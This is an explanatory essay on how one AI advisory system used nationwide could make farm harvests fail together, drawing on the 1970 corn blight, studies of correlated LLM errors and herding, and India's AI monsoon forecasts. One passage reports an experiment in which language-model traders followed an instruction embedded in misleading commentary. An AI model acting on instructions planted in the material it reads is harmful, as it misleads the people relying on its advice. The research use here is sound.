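An AI system that a whole country uses could cause a common-mode failure in four ways. Its model could contain an error that affects every region. Its advice could be good for each farm alone but lead all of them to sow the same crop in the same week. The service could go down, or attackers could take it over, just when farmers need it. And after years of relying on it, people may forget how to do the work by hand, so that a short interruption makes them lose a season.

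A group of AI-risk and agricultural researchers gave an early account of this danger in 2022. They imagined the same algorithms irrigating, fertilising and inspecting large areas of genetically identical plants. A model error or a badly calibrated sensor could over-fertilise all the plants, damage the microbes in the soil and cut yields across the whole area. They also worried that commercial farms would come to depend on a few machine-learning platforms, which would give attackers an obvious target.

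They were reasoning about what could happen, and there still seems to be no documented case of a shared AI system causing harvests to fail in several regions at once. Most of the evidence since then comes from finance, forecasting and tests of language models, so a ministry has to judge how far it applies to farms.

### Steadier regions, riskier country

Suppose a country has several regions of equal size whose harvests vary equally from year to year. The standard deviation of the national harvest, as a percentage of its expected value, is

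*national standard deviation* = σ√((1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of regions. σ is the standard deviation of one region's harvest, as a percentage of what that region expects. ρ is the correlation between any two regions, which is 0 if their good and bad years are unrelated and 1 if they always rise and fall together. (To derive the formula, add the variances of the *n* regions to the covariances of their *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, divide by *n*² and take the square root.)

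If ρ is 0, the formula reduces to σ/√*n*, and a country with many regions has a very steady harvest. If ρ is 1, it reduces to σ, and having many regions doesn't help. In between, extra regions lower the national figure, but never below σ√ρ.

The table applies this to an invented country with ten regions. All its figures are illustrative, and the probabilities assume a normal distribution.

| Illustrative ten-region country | Without AI | With AI |
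|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of one region (σ) | 10% | 8% |
| Correlation between regions (ρ) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Chance that a given region falls over 10% short | 15.9% | 10.6% |
| National standard deviation | 5.3% | 5.9% |
| Chance that the country falls over 10% short | 2.9% | 4.6% |
| Chance that the country falls over 20% short | 0.008% | 0.037% |

Every region's harvest has become steadier, so the AI would pass ten separate regional evaluations. Yet the country is more likely to have a bad year, and the proportional increase is larger for the worst years. The break-even correlation ρ solves 8²(1 + 9ρ) = 10²(1 + 9 × 0.2), which gives ρ = 0.375. Below that, the AI makes the national harvest steadier too.

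The comparison assumes that the AI leaves the average harvest unchanged. If it raised the average by about 1.2%, the chance of falling 10% below the old trend would return to 2.9%. It would have to raise the average by about 2.4% to offset the extra risk of a 20% shortfall. So a system that makes regional harvests more likely to fail together may still be worth having, but the ministry needs to know how much it adds to an average harvest and which losses the country could not survive.

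Real losses have fatter tails than a normal distribution, so extreme losses are more common than these figures suggest. A rare software fault would make the tail fatter still. Suppose that in the same invented country the AI cuts σ to 8% and leaves ρ at 0.2 in ordinary years, but each year there is a 2% chance of a fault that takes 15% off the harvest everywhere. The risk of a fault raises the chance of a national shortfall above 10% from 0.9% to about 2.7%, and fault years account for two-thirds of the 2.7%.

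A ministry could easily miss this. There is an 82% chance that ten years would pass without the fault, and the correlation measured over those years would be around 0.2, so the system would look like a clear improvement.

### The corn blight of 1970

The best-measured case of farms sharing one hidden fault involves corn seed. To produce hybrid seed, companies have to stop the seed-bearing plants from pollinating themselves, and they used to do this by paying workers to pull off the tassels by hand. From the early 1960s they widely used plants with "Texas male-sterile cytoplasm", which produce no working pollen. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus, and it carries a few genes of its own. According to Bauer's *The Corn Blight Problem*, an estimated 85–90% of American corn contained the Texas cytoplasm by 1970.

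The crop still looked diverse because companies bred their hybrids from many lines. AgWeb's *When the Corn Died* recounts that Art Hooker, a researcher at the University of Illinois, warned in the spring of 1970 that these varied hybrids shared a cytoplasm. A ministry could make the same mistake with software if it counted the apps its farmers use without checking which model or weather feed each app relies on.

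That year, a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight attacked plants with the Texas cytoplasm. It spread through the southeastern states between February and June and reached Minnesota and Ontario by late August. The 1 July forecast was for a yield of 83.1 bushels per acre, but the December estimate was 71.7, a drop of 13.7%, which Bauer rounds up to 15%. Production fell about 700 million bushels short of the 4.8 billion forecast.

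Other estimates are similar. Bruns (2017), in *Southern Corn Leaf Blight*, puts the loss at 15% of the crop, worth $1 billion at the time, and *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* puts it at about 16%. But drought also cut yields in 1970, so the shared cytoplasm did not cause all of the shortfall.

A blogger named Robert checked the total with a different method, extending each county's 1950–1969 yield trend to 1970. National production again came out about 15% below expectations. Yields were terrible in the southeast and poor in the southern part of the Corn Belt, but normal or good further north and west, which made up for some of the loss. This method doesn't separate blight from weather either.

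The crop had nearly the same weakness everywhere, but it did not fail in every region because the fungus needed warm, damp weather to thrive, and drought held it back in the western Corn Belt. Some software faults would also need a trigger, such as an unusual season, but others would not. A bad update can reach every region on the same day, whatever the weather.

There had been warnings. Bruns dates the discovery of the new strain to 1961, in the Philippines, and farmers in Illinois, Indiana and Iowa had scattered outbreaks in 1969. University of Wisconsin's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025) describes a small field trial before the epidemic, in which two researchers studying a different disease planted corn lines that were identical except for their cytoplasm. Only the lines with the Texas type were susceptible, so this simple comparison exposed a weakness that years of good harvests had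 not.

*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned* disputes the usual story of reckless breeders. It presents the epidemic, which lasted only one year, as a very unlucky result of a useful technology. That may be fair to the breeders, who could hardly have predicted how the fungus would evolve. But the companies' individually sensible decisions to save labour left nearly the whole national crop with the same weakness. No company had much reason to measure the combined risk, so a government would have had to do it.

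The quick recovery also depended a lot on luck. In 1971, growers outside the deep South planted 5–20% more resistant seed than expected, but Bauer considers the weather the most important factor. A cool, dry spell from mid-July to mid-August slowed the fungus and suited the corn. Yields set a record, even though about 55% of the acreage in the Corn Belt had slight or mild infections.

The industry could also go back to removing tassels by hand, as resistant seed required. Companies had stopped relying on that method only about a decade earlier. If thirty years had passed, they might have struggled to find people who knew how to organise it.

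The epidemic led scientists to examine other major crops for the same kind of uniformity (National Research Council, *Managing Global Genetic Resources*, 1993). A ministry could similarly list the models, data feeds and cloud services behind its farm software.

### Different models, same mistakes

Buying from several suppliers helps avoid a shared error only if their models make different mistakes, and large language models often make the same ones.

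*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and a CV-rating task. On one set of questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models from different companies. A ministry that buys the best model from each of three suppliers may therefore get less diversity than it expects.

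Taking a vote among models doesn't solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

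Forecasting is closer to what a farm adviser does. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro contrasts this with the 0.1–0.3 that earlier research reported for people. This probably overstates the difference, because all three models face the same outcome, so an unforeseeable event pushes all their errors in the same direction. Three forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception.

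In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) apply the formula from the ten-region example to AI traders. They gave seven language models 64 market scenarios and removed the part of each model's trading that responded to a share being too cheap or too expensive. The remaining trading was correlated across models, and more so among the more capable ones. Averaging it over any number of models could remove only about half of its variance.

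They then simulated a market, where whether the correlation did harm depended on the traders' information. When the traders had an accurate estimate of a share's value, adding AI traders kept the price closer to it. When every trader also read commentary that described the estimate as 25–30% too high, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. The commentary included an instruction to trade on the lower figure, so the experiment partly measured how closely the models followed bad instructions. But an AI farm adviser that reads a corrupted weather feed would be in much the same position.

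Farm models can fail together when their data have the same gaps. Galaz, Centeno and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence, systemic risks, and sustainability*, warn that a model developed on large, data-rich farms may give damaging advice on small ones, and that models built on past ecological conditions are likely to fail when ecosystems shift. Competing suppliers often have to use the same satellite images and weather records. If those records contain little data on one kind of farm, or no year like the coming one, every supplier that uses them has the same gap.

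None of these experiments tested crop models, and a rainfall model works very differently from a chatbot. Its errors might overlap with a competitor's more or less than a chatbot's do. The ministry can't assume that the models' errors are independent just because the companies are independent.

### Good advice that everyone follows

Even correct advice can make harvests fail together. Maize is especially vulnerable to heat and drought around flowering. If farmers sow over four weeks, a ten-day heatwave hits only some of their fields at that stage, but if they all follow advice to sow on the best date, it could hit nearly all of them. Many of Telangana's farmers probably lost money by guessing wrong about the monsoon, but their wrong guesses also spread out the sowing.

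Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a more accurate tool can make a group worse off. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that ranks them somewhat better. If both use the algorithm, the firm that picks second has to take the next name on the same list, so any mistake in the list affects both choices, whereas ranking the applicants itself would add an independent judgement.

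They show that, under fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy at which each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither used it. This loss doesn't require a drought, attack or other shock. It arises when the algorithm is only slightly better than human judgement, and a nearly perfect one would still be worth sharing. The parallel with farming is loose, because farmers don't compete for the same field the way firms compete for an applicant, but they do compete for canal water, seed and buyers.

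Livestock farmers in Australia may have suffered from acting on the same forecast in 2023. From March, the Bureau of Meteorology warned of a hot, dry summer under El Niño. In *Did BOM's El Nino forecast bomb the 2023 cattle market?*, an article in the trade publication Beef Central, Nason and Barker (2024) describe how farmers who remembered the drought of 2019 rushed to sell sheep and cattle, although many still had good grass and water. The main cattle price index fell 60% over the year. Then heavy rain fell across much of the east. Nason and Barker also recall a forecast of good rain in Queensland in 2014, which led many farmers to plant in barely moist soil and then wait for rain that hardly came.

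Sources disagree about how much the forecast contributed to the fall in prices. In Farm Weekly's *Farmers question accuracy of BoM rainfall forecasts*, the Bureau said there was no evidence that its El Niño declaration or any of its outlooks had significantly affected livestock prices. It also said its 23 November outlook had pointed to average or wetter conditions across much of the continent, according to Beef Central's *BOM defends El Nino forecast after widespread criticism*. Strong (2023), the head of an industry body, called the declaration one of many reasons for the fall and also cited a massive increase in supply. The forecast probably contributed, but it would be wrong to blame it for the whole 60% fall.

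ChatGPT outages provide better evidence that a shared tool can align people's decisions. *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) compares 21 full outages during US stock market hours in 2023 and 2024 with the same times of day over the previous five trading days. Small investors made 6.3% fewer trades during outages. Volatility specific to single companies was 12.1% lower, and volatility common to the whole market was 27.5% lower. Access to ChatGPT therefore seems to increase both kinds of volatility, especially the market-wide kind, which diversification cannot remove. The study has no data on which investors used ChatGPT or what they asked it, so it can't trace any particular trade to the tool.

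An AI service could avoid this by giving different farms different advice, but language models are not naturally good at varying their answers. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 models to name things such as a city or a letter, and rewarded them for giving a different answer from a partner. Two people gave the same answer 4% of the time, compared with 27% for two copies of the same model, even though the models often reasoned correctly that they should choose something obscure. Pairing different models reduced the overlap, as did telling a model to write out a long list of answers and pick one at random.

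Instead of relying on the model, a ministry could use ordinary software to choose each farm's sowing date by lottery from the range that suits that farm. Some farmers would get a slightly worse date, and the ministry would have to tell them why and might have to compensate them.

Prices can also correct herding if they move in time. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which AI agents chose the carriers. The agents made extremely similar choices at first, but how long this lasted depended on the market's institutions, because prices, capacity and ratings responded to those choices. Farmers get much slower feedback. A shortage of groundnut seed may warn them before they sow, but a glut of groundnuts usually appears only at harvest, when it is too late to switch crops.

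### Outages, attacks and lost skills

Cyberattacks have already stopped parts of the food system. In 2021, a ransomware attack halted the plants of JBS, the world's largest meat processor, even though the animals, workers and buildings were all there. Down To Earth's *Replacing humans with machines is leaving truckloads of food stranded and unusable* cites this case and more recent attacks that took down online ordering at major US grocery chains and delayed deliveries of food that was in stock. Ransomware also hit NEW Cooperative in 2021, which supplies grain to feed 11 million farm animals in the United States.

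These attacks affected processing and distribution, so they are weak evidence about harvests, but they show that food can exist and still be unavailable. If a database can't confirm a shipment, nobody can legally release, insure or sell it. If a ministry automates grain movements or food aid, a failure in that system could therefore cause a shortage even after a good harvest.

Ordinary outages are more frequent than attacks. Xiaoxue He studied 21 of them, about one every five weeks, counting only those during US trading hours. Most farm uses could tolerate an outage of a few hours. A farmer can read a sowing forecast the next morning, but if an irrigation controller stops during a heatwave, the crops may suffer before then. An outage of several days in the planting window would be serious for almost any use, and it would affect every region sowing at the time.

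How much an AI outage disrupts farming depends largely on where the software runs. *AIDA* (2026) matched a registry of AI outages with activity by automated traders on blockchains. During outages, people released less new trading code, but existing bots kept trading because they needed the AI service only to be written, not to run. Similarly, a farm tool that stores its latest advice on the phone would keep working if the server failed, while one that consults a remote model for every decision would stop. However, a ministry would find it harder to switch off a faulty tool that runs locally.

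People can take over from a failed system only if they still know how. The Down To Earth article describes how businesses treat manual procedures as an unnecessary cost, abandon them and stop training staff for emergencies they don't expect. In its scenario for a long outage, digital records stop matching the actual stock within days. After about 72 hours, people have to step in, but the paper procedures are gone. The scenario is a stress test based on earlier incidents, and nobody has measured how quickly the skills disappear. Some Australian farmers managed to override the systems during the JBS attack, so the loss of skills is not inevitable.

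Farmers could lose the skill of judging when the monsoon has started, and the loss could be hard to notice because they get so little practice. They make that judgement once a year, whereas a warehouse worker can rehearse a manual release every week. Someone who starts farming with an app may, after ten years, never have made the judgement alone. The app's success makes this worse because nobody practises without it while it is right. If it then fails, regions that would once have coped in different ways all lack the same skill.

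### Were farms independent before?

Defenders of AI can fairly point out that farms were never independent. They share weather, seed, fertiliser suppliers and government policy. Sri Lanka's 2021 fertiliser ban applied to every farm in the country, and neither the ban, the corn blight nor the Australian forecasts needed AI. The baseline for judging AI is therefore the correlation that already exists, which is why the invented country starts at 0.2 rather than zero.

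AI could even lower that correlation. Many governments give one recommendation for a whole district or crop, whereas software can tailor advice to each field. A farmer who would have copied a neighbour might get a better suggestion. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes Federal Reserve experiments in which AI agents followed the crowd less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. The survey also cites a test in which models copied analysts' ratings they were shown, and notes that nobody knows which tendency dominates in live markets.

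Some of the models' errors may not be new. Spiro found that before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters were already biased on much the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87, though across only five topics. Spiro also did not detect the models' errors spreading into the forecasts of an online community of experienced forecasters, but the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Those forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. Farmers with no other adviser may well defer to a model more.

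*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) also argues that some common objections to shared algorithms are weak, including the claim that they make it more likely that someone will be rejected everywhere. But the paper deals with decisions about people, in areas such as hiring and lending. Harvests differ because a failure in one region makes a failure in another more dangerous, whereas rejecting one applicant doesn't reduce the supply of jobs.

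The reply shows that AI need not make farms more alike. It is less effective against the concern about common-mode failure, because varied advice can still contain a shared error. A model that underestimates how much nitrogen crops need could recommend a different dose for each farm and still make every dose too low, reducing all the harvests at once.

Better data could settle much of this, but harvest records alone would take too long to accumulate. If AI raised the correlation in the invented country from 0.2 to 0.5, a standard statistical test comparing ten harvests before the change with ten after would detect it only about 40% of the time.

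Farmers' decisions are quicker to measure. A ministry could compare sowing dates, crop choices and fertiliser doses in districts with and without the system, and see within one season whether they had become less varied where it was used. It could also record the error in the advice for each region, then check whether the errors went in the same direction across regions and suppliers. Outages offer another test, as they did with ChatGPT. If farmers' decisions become more varied whenever the service is down, the service was probably making them more alike.

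If the spread stayed as wide as before and errors in one region did little to predict errors in another, a ministry could worry much less about herding and everyday model errors. It would still know little about rare faults and attacks. To estimate how often those happen, it would need incident records pooled from many countries, because no single country would see enough of them.

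## What can be tested before the sowing date

A ministry facing a sowing date can't wait for other countries' incident records, but it can learn a lot about an AI system in a few weeks or months. India's AI monsoon forecasts are a good example because the researchers published their tests, their standard for release and the first season's results.

| Test | Rough time needed | Faults it can expose |
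|---|---|---|
| Hindcasts | Days to weeks | Poor accuracy in past seasons |
| Comparison with what farmers already know | Days, once the hindcasts exist | Forecasts that add nothing |
| Running the system without acting on it | Weeks | Broken data feeds and late forecasts |
| Message trials | Weeks | Messages that farmers misread or distrust |
| Small randomised field trial | One season | Advice that changes nothing or does harm |

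### Hindcasts

In a hindcast, a model forecasts past seasons that its developers kept out of its training. AI models suit this test because they can run through decades quickly, in exactly the version that farmers will rely on. Conventional weather models solve physical equations on supercomputers, so rerunning many past years takes a lot of computing time, and agencies often do it with a different configuration from the one they use live.

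*Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues, 2026) tests how well six AI models and one conventional model predict when the monsoon rains start in each part of India. Each place has only one onset a year, and many of the models had trained on weather from 1979 to about 2018, which left at most about six later seasons for a fair test. India's rain-gauge records go back much further, so the team also ran the openly available models on 1965–1978. Weather data from before the satellite era are less accurate, so the results for those years may understate how well the models work today.

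Many hindcasts start shortly before a known event and check whether the model predicts it, which makes false alarms hard to detect. A false alarm can ruin a farmer who sows after early showers and then loses the seedlings in a dry spell. Masiwal and colleagues therefore measured false alarms and missed onsets as well as the average error in days.

In central India's main monsoon zone, most models' forecasts up to 15 days ahead were about two days closer to the true onset than the historical average date was. At 16 to 30 days, most did about as well as the average date or worse. The models looked better against the average date when the researchers added 1965–1978 to the recent seasons. This increased the average date's error by about a day, probably because onset dates had been more unusual in the earlier period.

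The team chose two AI models for India's ministry of agriculture: Google's NeuralGCM and AIFS, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The University of Chicago, which led the evaluation, announced that these two had consistently outperformed the others. According to the benchmark, however, no model was best in every region and on every measure, the sample was too small for a definite ranking, and practical considerations also influenced the choice. A ministry should read the test results, because a supplier's announcement will often sound more certain.

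### What farmers already know

Outperforming a forecast based only on average onset dates is a weak test. If the rains usually start in mid-June and the fields are still dry at the end of the month, any farmer knows that the monsoon is late, but such a forecast still treats the onset as having probably already happened.

Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, built a more realistic baseline, which they call the evolving-expectations model. It contains no AI. It places a small bell curve on each past onset date in an area and averages the curves to get a smooth probability for every date. As the season goes on without rain, it drops the dates that have passed and scales up the rest:

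*P*(onset in a given week, if it has not happened yet) = *P*(onset in that week) / *P*(onset after today)

For one area in and around Telangana, the historical record gives a 9% chance that the rains will start in the week after 26 June. If they haven't started by 26 June, the chance rises to 42%. (Dividing 9% by 42% shows that they start after that date in about 21% of years.)

Aitken and colleagues argue that a forecaster should release a forecast only if it improves on this baseline. Some farmers will follow an official forecast and set aside what they already knew, so a forecast worse than their own expectations would harm them. The forecast should also be well calibrated, which means that events it gives a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

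The researchers compared forecasts using several measures, including the Brier score. They calculated it by squaring the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the rains started that week, 0 if they didn't) for each possible week, then adding up the results. A lower score is better. If the rains started in the week after 26 June, the 42% forecast would score (1 − 0.42)² = 0.34 for that week, and the 9% forecast would score 0.83.

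Used alone, the AI models failed the release standard for forecasts more than a week ahead. NeuralGCM's raw forecasts were overconfident and did worse than the simple evolving-expectations model. After the researchers corrected the overconfidence, the simple model still did better on some measures at longer lead times. AIFS, which gave one forecast instead of a range of possible outcomes, did worse than NeuralGCM on these measures.

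The definition of onset explains part of the failure. For a farmer, the monsoon has started only if the first proper wet spell lasts five days and no ten-day dry spell follows within the next 30 days. To predict a true onset 30 days ahead, a model has to forecast rain 60 days ahead, which current AI models can't do with any skill.

A ministry that had compared the AI models only with average dates might have released them for the wrong lead times. Once the hindcasts exist, comparing the models with farmers' knowledge takes almost no extra work, so there is no good reason to skip it in an emergency.

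### Blending the three forecasts

The researchers solved the problem by combining all three models. NeuralGCM calculates the large-scale movement of air with physical equations and uses neural networks for other processes. AIFS is trained entirely on past weather data. Both predict rainfall but contain little information about whether a wet spell at a given time of year tends to last. The evolving-expectations model has that information but can't forecast the coming weather.

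The blend is a statistical regression that gives five probabilities, one for onset in each of the next four weeks and one for later. In simplified form, for each week *j*:

log(*P*(week *j*) / *P*(after week 4)) = a weighted sum of the historical expectation, the two AI rain forecasts and their products

The products let the weight given to a rain forecast vary with the time of year. If AIFS predicts a wet week when early rain is usually followed by a dry spell, the blend gives the forecast much less weight than it would in a week when onset is likely. The blend can also rely more on the AI models for next week and more on the historical record for the fourth week. Fitting the weights to past outcomes also corrects the overconfidence.

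Because of this flexibility, the blend could reflect quirks of the years used to fit it. The full formula has about 150 adjustable weights, which the researchers fitted to 25 seasons in 32 areas. To check, they left out one year at a time, fitted the weights to the others and forecast the missing year. They then tested the finished blend on 1965–1978.

| Test period | Brier score compared with historical dates alone | Compared with evolving expectations |
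|---|---|---|
| 2000–2024 | 5–10% better over four weeks | Better up to four weeks ahead, by about 15% at one week |
| 1965–1978 | Better, by a smaller margin | Better up to three weeks ahead |
| 2025 | About 20% better | Better overall |

The blend was only about as accurate in 2025 as in a typical year. Its 2025 result looks the most impressive because the comparison was with historical dates, which were a poor guide to that season. The monsoon reached mainland India eight days early, on 24 May, then stalled on 29 May for more than two weeks.

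None of the historical tests was fully independent of the data used to train or choose the models. Both AI models had trained on weather from 2000 to 2018, and AIFS's training ran through 2022. Leaving a year out of the regression doesn't remove it from the AI models' training data. The researchers found no sign that the models did better on years they had trained on, and neither model had trained specifically to predict the monsoon's onset, so the resulting bias may be small. The 1965–1978 seasons were outside the training data, but the team had used them to choose the two models. The 2025 test was a better check because the researchers placed each forecast in a public archive as they produced it, so nobody could improve it afterwards. Any ministry could archive its forecasts this way at little cost.

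### Running the system without acting on it

In a shadow run, staff operate the system live and record its advice but send nothing to farmers. This can reveal problems that hindcasts miss. India's hindcasts started from a carefully reconstructed record of past weather, while the live forecasts had to use whatever data the American and European weather agencies had just published. A shadow run also tests whether staff can produce a live forecast on time every week.

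India seems to have released the AI forecasts without a full season of shadow running, which might have exposed some of the problems that followed. The team had prepared forecasts for 32 areas, but the monsoon had passed the southernmost ones before the texts started, leaving 28. In seven areas, the rains that matter for crops began before any forecast went out. In five more, one forecast went out one to three days after those rains began. This was partly because the ministry kept sending texts until the national weather service declared that the monsoon had reached at least half of an area, and the weather service uses a different definition of onset.

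Aitken and colleagues left these late forecasts out of their accuracy scores because the model did not cause the delays. That is fair when evaluating a model, but a farmer gains nothing from a forecast that arrives after the rain. A ministry should therefore also score the whole service, counting late and missing messages as failures.

During a shadow run, staff can also safely cut off or corrupt a data feed, or switch off the server, to see whether the system stops or keeps issuing confident advice. A few weeks may be enough to find such faults, but staff will learn much less about accuracy in that time, because even a full season adds only one onset in each area.

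### Testing the message

An accurate forecast can still mislead people who misunderstand it. Testing the wording is quick and puts no crops at risk, so a ministry can do it while it waits for other results.

PxD, a non-profit that provides digital advice to farmers, tested rainfall forecasts with coffee growers in India. It randomly assigned some users to receive a probability, such as a 60% chance of an inch or more of rain, along with a median amount, and others to receive only a single expected amount. Farmers who received the probabilities trusted the forecasts more, and their own expectations became more precise and closer to the forecast. This is encouraging, but more trust helps farmers only if the forecasts are reliable.

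Probabilities also let farmers make different decisions from the same forecast. If the forecast gives a 30% chance that the first rains will be a false start, a family that would be ruined by losing its crop might wait, while one with a salary from outside farming might sow. Aitken and colleagues prove that, if a forecast is well calibrated, replacing the probabilities with a plain yes or no can't make farmers better off on average and may make them worse off. Varied decisions would also spread out sowing dates, though the proof doesn't cover that benefit.

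For the 2025 release, PxD (2025) tested several rounds of messages with farmers. Conversations with farmers also changed the forecast. Most of them did not regard rain in April or May as part of the monsoon, so the researchers counted only onsets after the monsoon had reached Kerala, on India's southern tip.

Satisfaction surveys are much weaker evidence. In 2024, PxD and its partners sent forecasts from an earlier system to more than 9 million farmers. 90% of those surveyed found the forecasts useful for planting, but the survey covered only 339 farmers. Farmers can also find a forecast useful for a decision and learn only at harvest that the decision was a bad one.

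### The 2025 release and farmers' decisions

The ministry sent the AI forecasts to about 38.8 million farmers in 13 states, in five regional languages, according to the Indian government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Indian Agriculture* (PIB, 2026). In follow-up surveys in Madhya Pradesh and Bihar, 31–52% of farmers reported changing their planting decisions because of the forecasts, mainly when to prepare the land and sow, and which crops and inputs to use.

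That figure is probably too high to use as *a*, the share of households that act on a system, when calculating the benefits lost by waiting. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes large random samples of 7,275 farmers in Madhya Pradesh and 4,050 in Bihar. But the surveys had no comparison group without forecasts, and farmers adjust their plans to the weather every year. Government call centres interviewed the farmers, some of whom may have given the answers they thought the callers wanted.

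Changed decisions don't prove that a forecast helped, because a confident but wrong forecast would change them too. Aitken and colleagues recommend measuring decisions instead of yields, partly because a forecast can help a cautious farmer even if it lowers the average yield. For instance, the farmer may buy a hardier seed that yields less in good years. But their argument that changed decisions indicate a benefit assumes that the forecast is well calibrated, that it includes what farmers already know, and that one farmer's decision doesn't affect another's income. The last assumption fails if millions of farmers switch to the same crop.

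Michael Kremer, an economist who co-founded PxD and co-directs the initiative behind the forecasts, estimated that they would probably bring farmers more than $100 for each dollar the government spent. He may be right, but the 2025 surveys could not measure this return.

### A field trial inside a rollout

The randomised trial in Telangana tested an older forecasting method. A trial of the AI version began in Odisha in 2025, partly because the state's system for recorded voice calls lacked the capacity to reach every farmer. The government therefore chose 57 administrative blocks at random to receive calls with the forecast. When a service cannot reach everyone at first, a lottery is a fair way to share it and gives researchers a valid comparison with little extra effort.

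In the trial described in *Experimental study of Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination (Round 1)* (Harigaya, 2025), farmers in every block were already due to receive the AI forecast by text. The trial can therefore show whether adding voice calls helps, but not whether the forecast is better than no forecast. If calls make no difference, the texts may already have provided all the benefit, or the forecast may have had none.

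The researchers completed 2,058 interviews on farmers' early decisions. According to an update in the AEA RCT Registry (2026), they planned a second survey on yields, sales and spending for February 2026 and moved the end of the trial to June. PxD's registry lists the experiment as completed but gives no results. Even a simple trial that starts on time may therefore produce harvest results too late for the next sowing season, while data on sowing decisions can be ready within months. To measure the effect of the forecast itself, a ministry has to leave some places without it for a while, which is much easier before a national release than after.

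### The 2026 season

Mukherjee reports that the weather service's 2026 system covers 3,196 blocks in 15 states and one union territory. Every Wednesday, it issues probabilities for the monsoon's progress up to four weeks ahead. Earth sciences minister Jitendra Singh put its margin of error at around four days, according to Outlook Business. A single figure can hardly describe the error of both a one-week and a four-week forecast, so a ministry should ask for the error at each lead time.

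There seems to be no published score for the system's 2026 forecasts yet, and the good results from 2025 may not carry over. The minister described the new system as a combination of AI and conventional weather models, whereas the 2025 blend combined two AI models with historical rainfall. The new system also covers much smaller areas. If a supplier changes the model or the size of the areas, the ministry should ask for new hindcasts.

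In 2026, a different forecast by the same weather service missed by more than twice its stated margin of error. *When the rains miss ‘Ashar’* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) reports that on 15 May the service predicted the monsoon would reach Kerala by 26 May, but the rains arrived nine days later, on 4 June. The stated margin was four days, according to Deccan Chronicle's *DC Edit* (2026).

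The Kerala forecast gives a single date for one part of the coast, and Aitken and colleagues note that onset there correlates little with onset in the rest of India. Its error is therefore not evidence about the block-level system. Farmers may not distinguish between the two, though, and could lose trust in both.

The Kerala forecast does show how a long record of success can end. By the weather service's own count, every forecast from 2005 to 2024 except 2015's was correct to within four days, and the 2025 forecast was three days out. That made ten correct forecasts in a row before it failed again. Both failures came in strong El Niño years. Two cases prove little, but a ministry is most likely to rush out a forecasting system in such a year.

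### How much 39 good seasons prove

Suppose a system has been through *n* past seasons without a disastrous failure, and each season has the same chance *p* of one. The probability of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest *p* that still gives a clean record at least a 5% chance is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

A perfect record over the 25 seasons from 2000 to 2024 would put an upper limit of about 11% on the rate of disastrous failure. Adding the 14 seasons from 1965 to 1978 would lower that limit to about 7%, so the system could still fail disastrously about once in 14 years. The true rate may be far lower, but the hindcasts can't establish that.

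The ministry also has to define a disastrous failure before it sees the results. Average scores such as those in the Indian tests could hide one terrible season among many good ones. The ministry might define a disastrous failure as advice that led most farmers in several regions to sow at least three weeks too early.

If the ministry excludes every year that either AI model trained on, only 2023, 2024 and the 14 early seasons remain, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises to 17%. It rises further if the ministry counts only seasons like the coming one, because the record includes only a handful of El Niño years with severe shortages of monsoon rain, such as 1965, 1972, 2002, 2009 and 2015. With five seasons and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

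| Seasons without a failure | Highest failure rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 39 | 7% |
| 149 | 2% |

The invented ten-region country had an illustrative 2% chance each year of a fault that hit every region. A ministry would need 149 seasons without such a fault to rule out a higher rate, far more than it could observe before the next sowing date. How much risk it can accept depends on how much harm waiting would cause.

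The calculation also requires past seasons to resemble the next one, which is less likely as the climate warms. It covers only failures that past weather would have revealed, because a hindcast runs one fixed version of the model on clean data. Testing more seasons would not reveal the effects of a bad update, a cyberattack or a rush by farmers to sow the same crop.

The 7% limit applies when a ministry knows only the system's record. If engineers also understand why the system fails, they can test that weakness directly or reduce the damage, for instance by blocking any advice to sow before a certain date.

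### Why thousands of farms don't replace more seasons

Testing on thousands of farms can't make up for testing in too few seasons, because the farms all share the same weather. Aitken and colleagues give the example of a forecast that puts the chance of a flood at 80%. If no flood comes, a trial with any number of farmers will measure what they spent on precautions but not what those precautions would have saved in a flood, even though the forecast may have been excellent.

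More farms reduce only the noise that comes from differences between farms. If a trial covers *S* seasons and *F* farm results in total, the standard error of the estimated benefit is roughly

√(*v*²/*S* + *w*²/*F*)

where *v* is how much the true benefit varies from season to season and *w* is the noise in each farm's result. As *F* grows, the second term disappears, but the first doesn't change.

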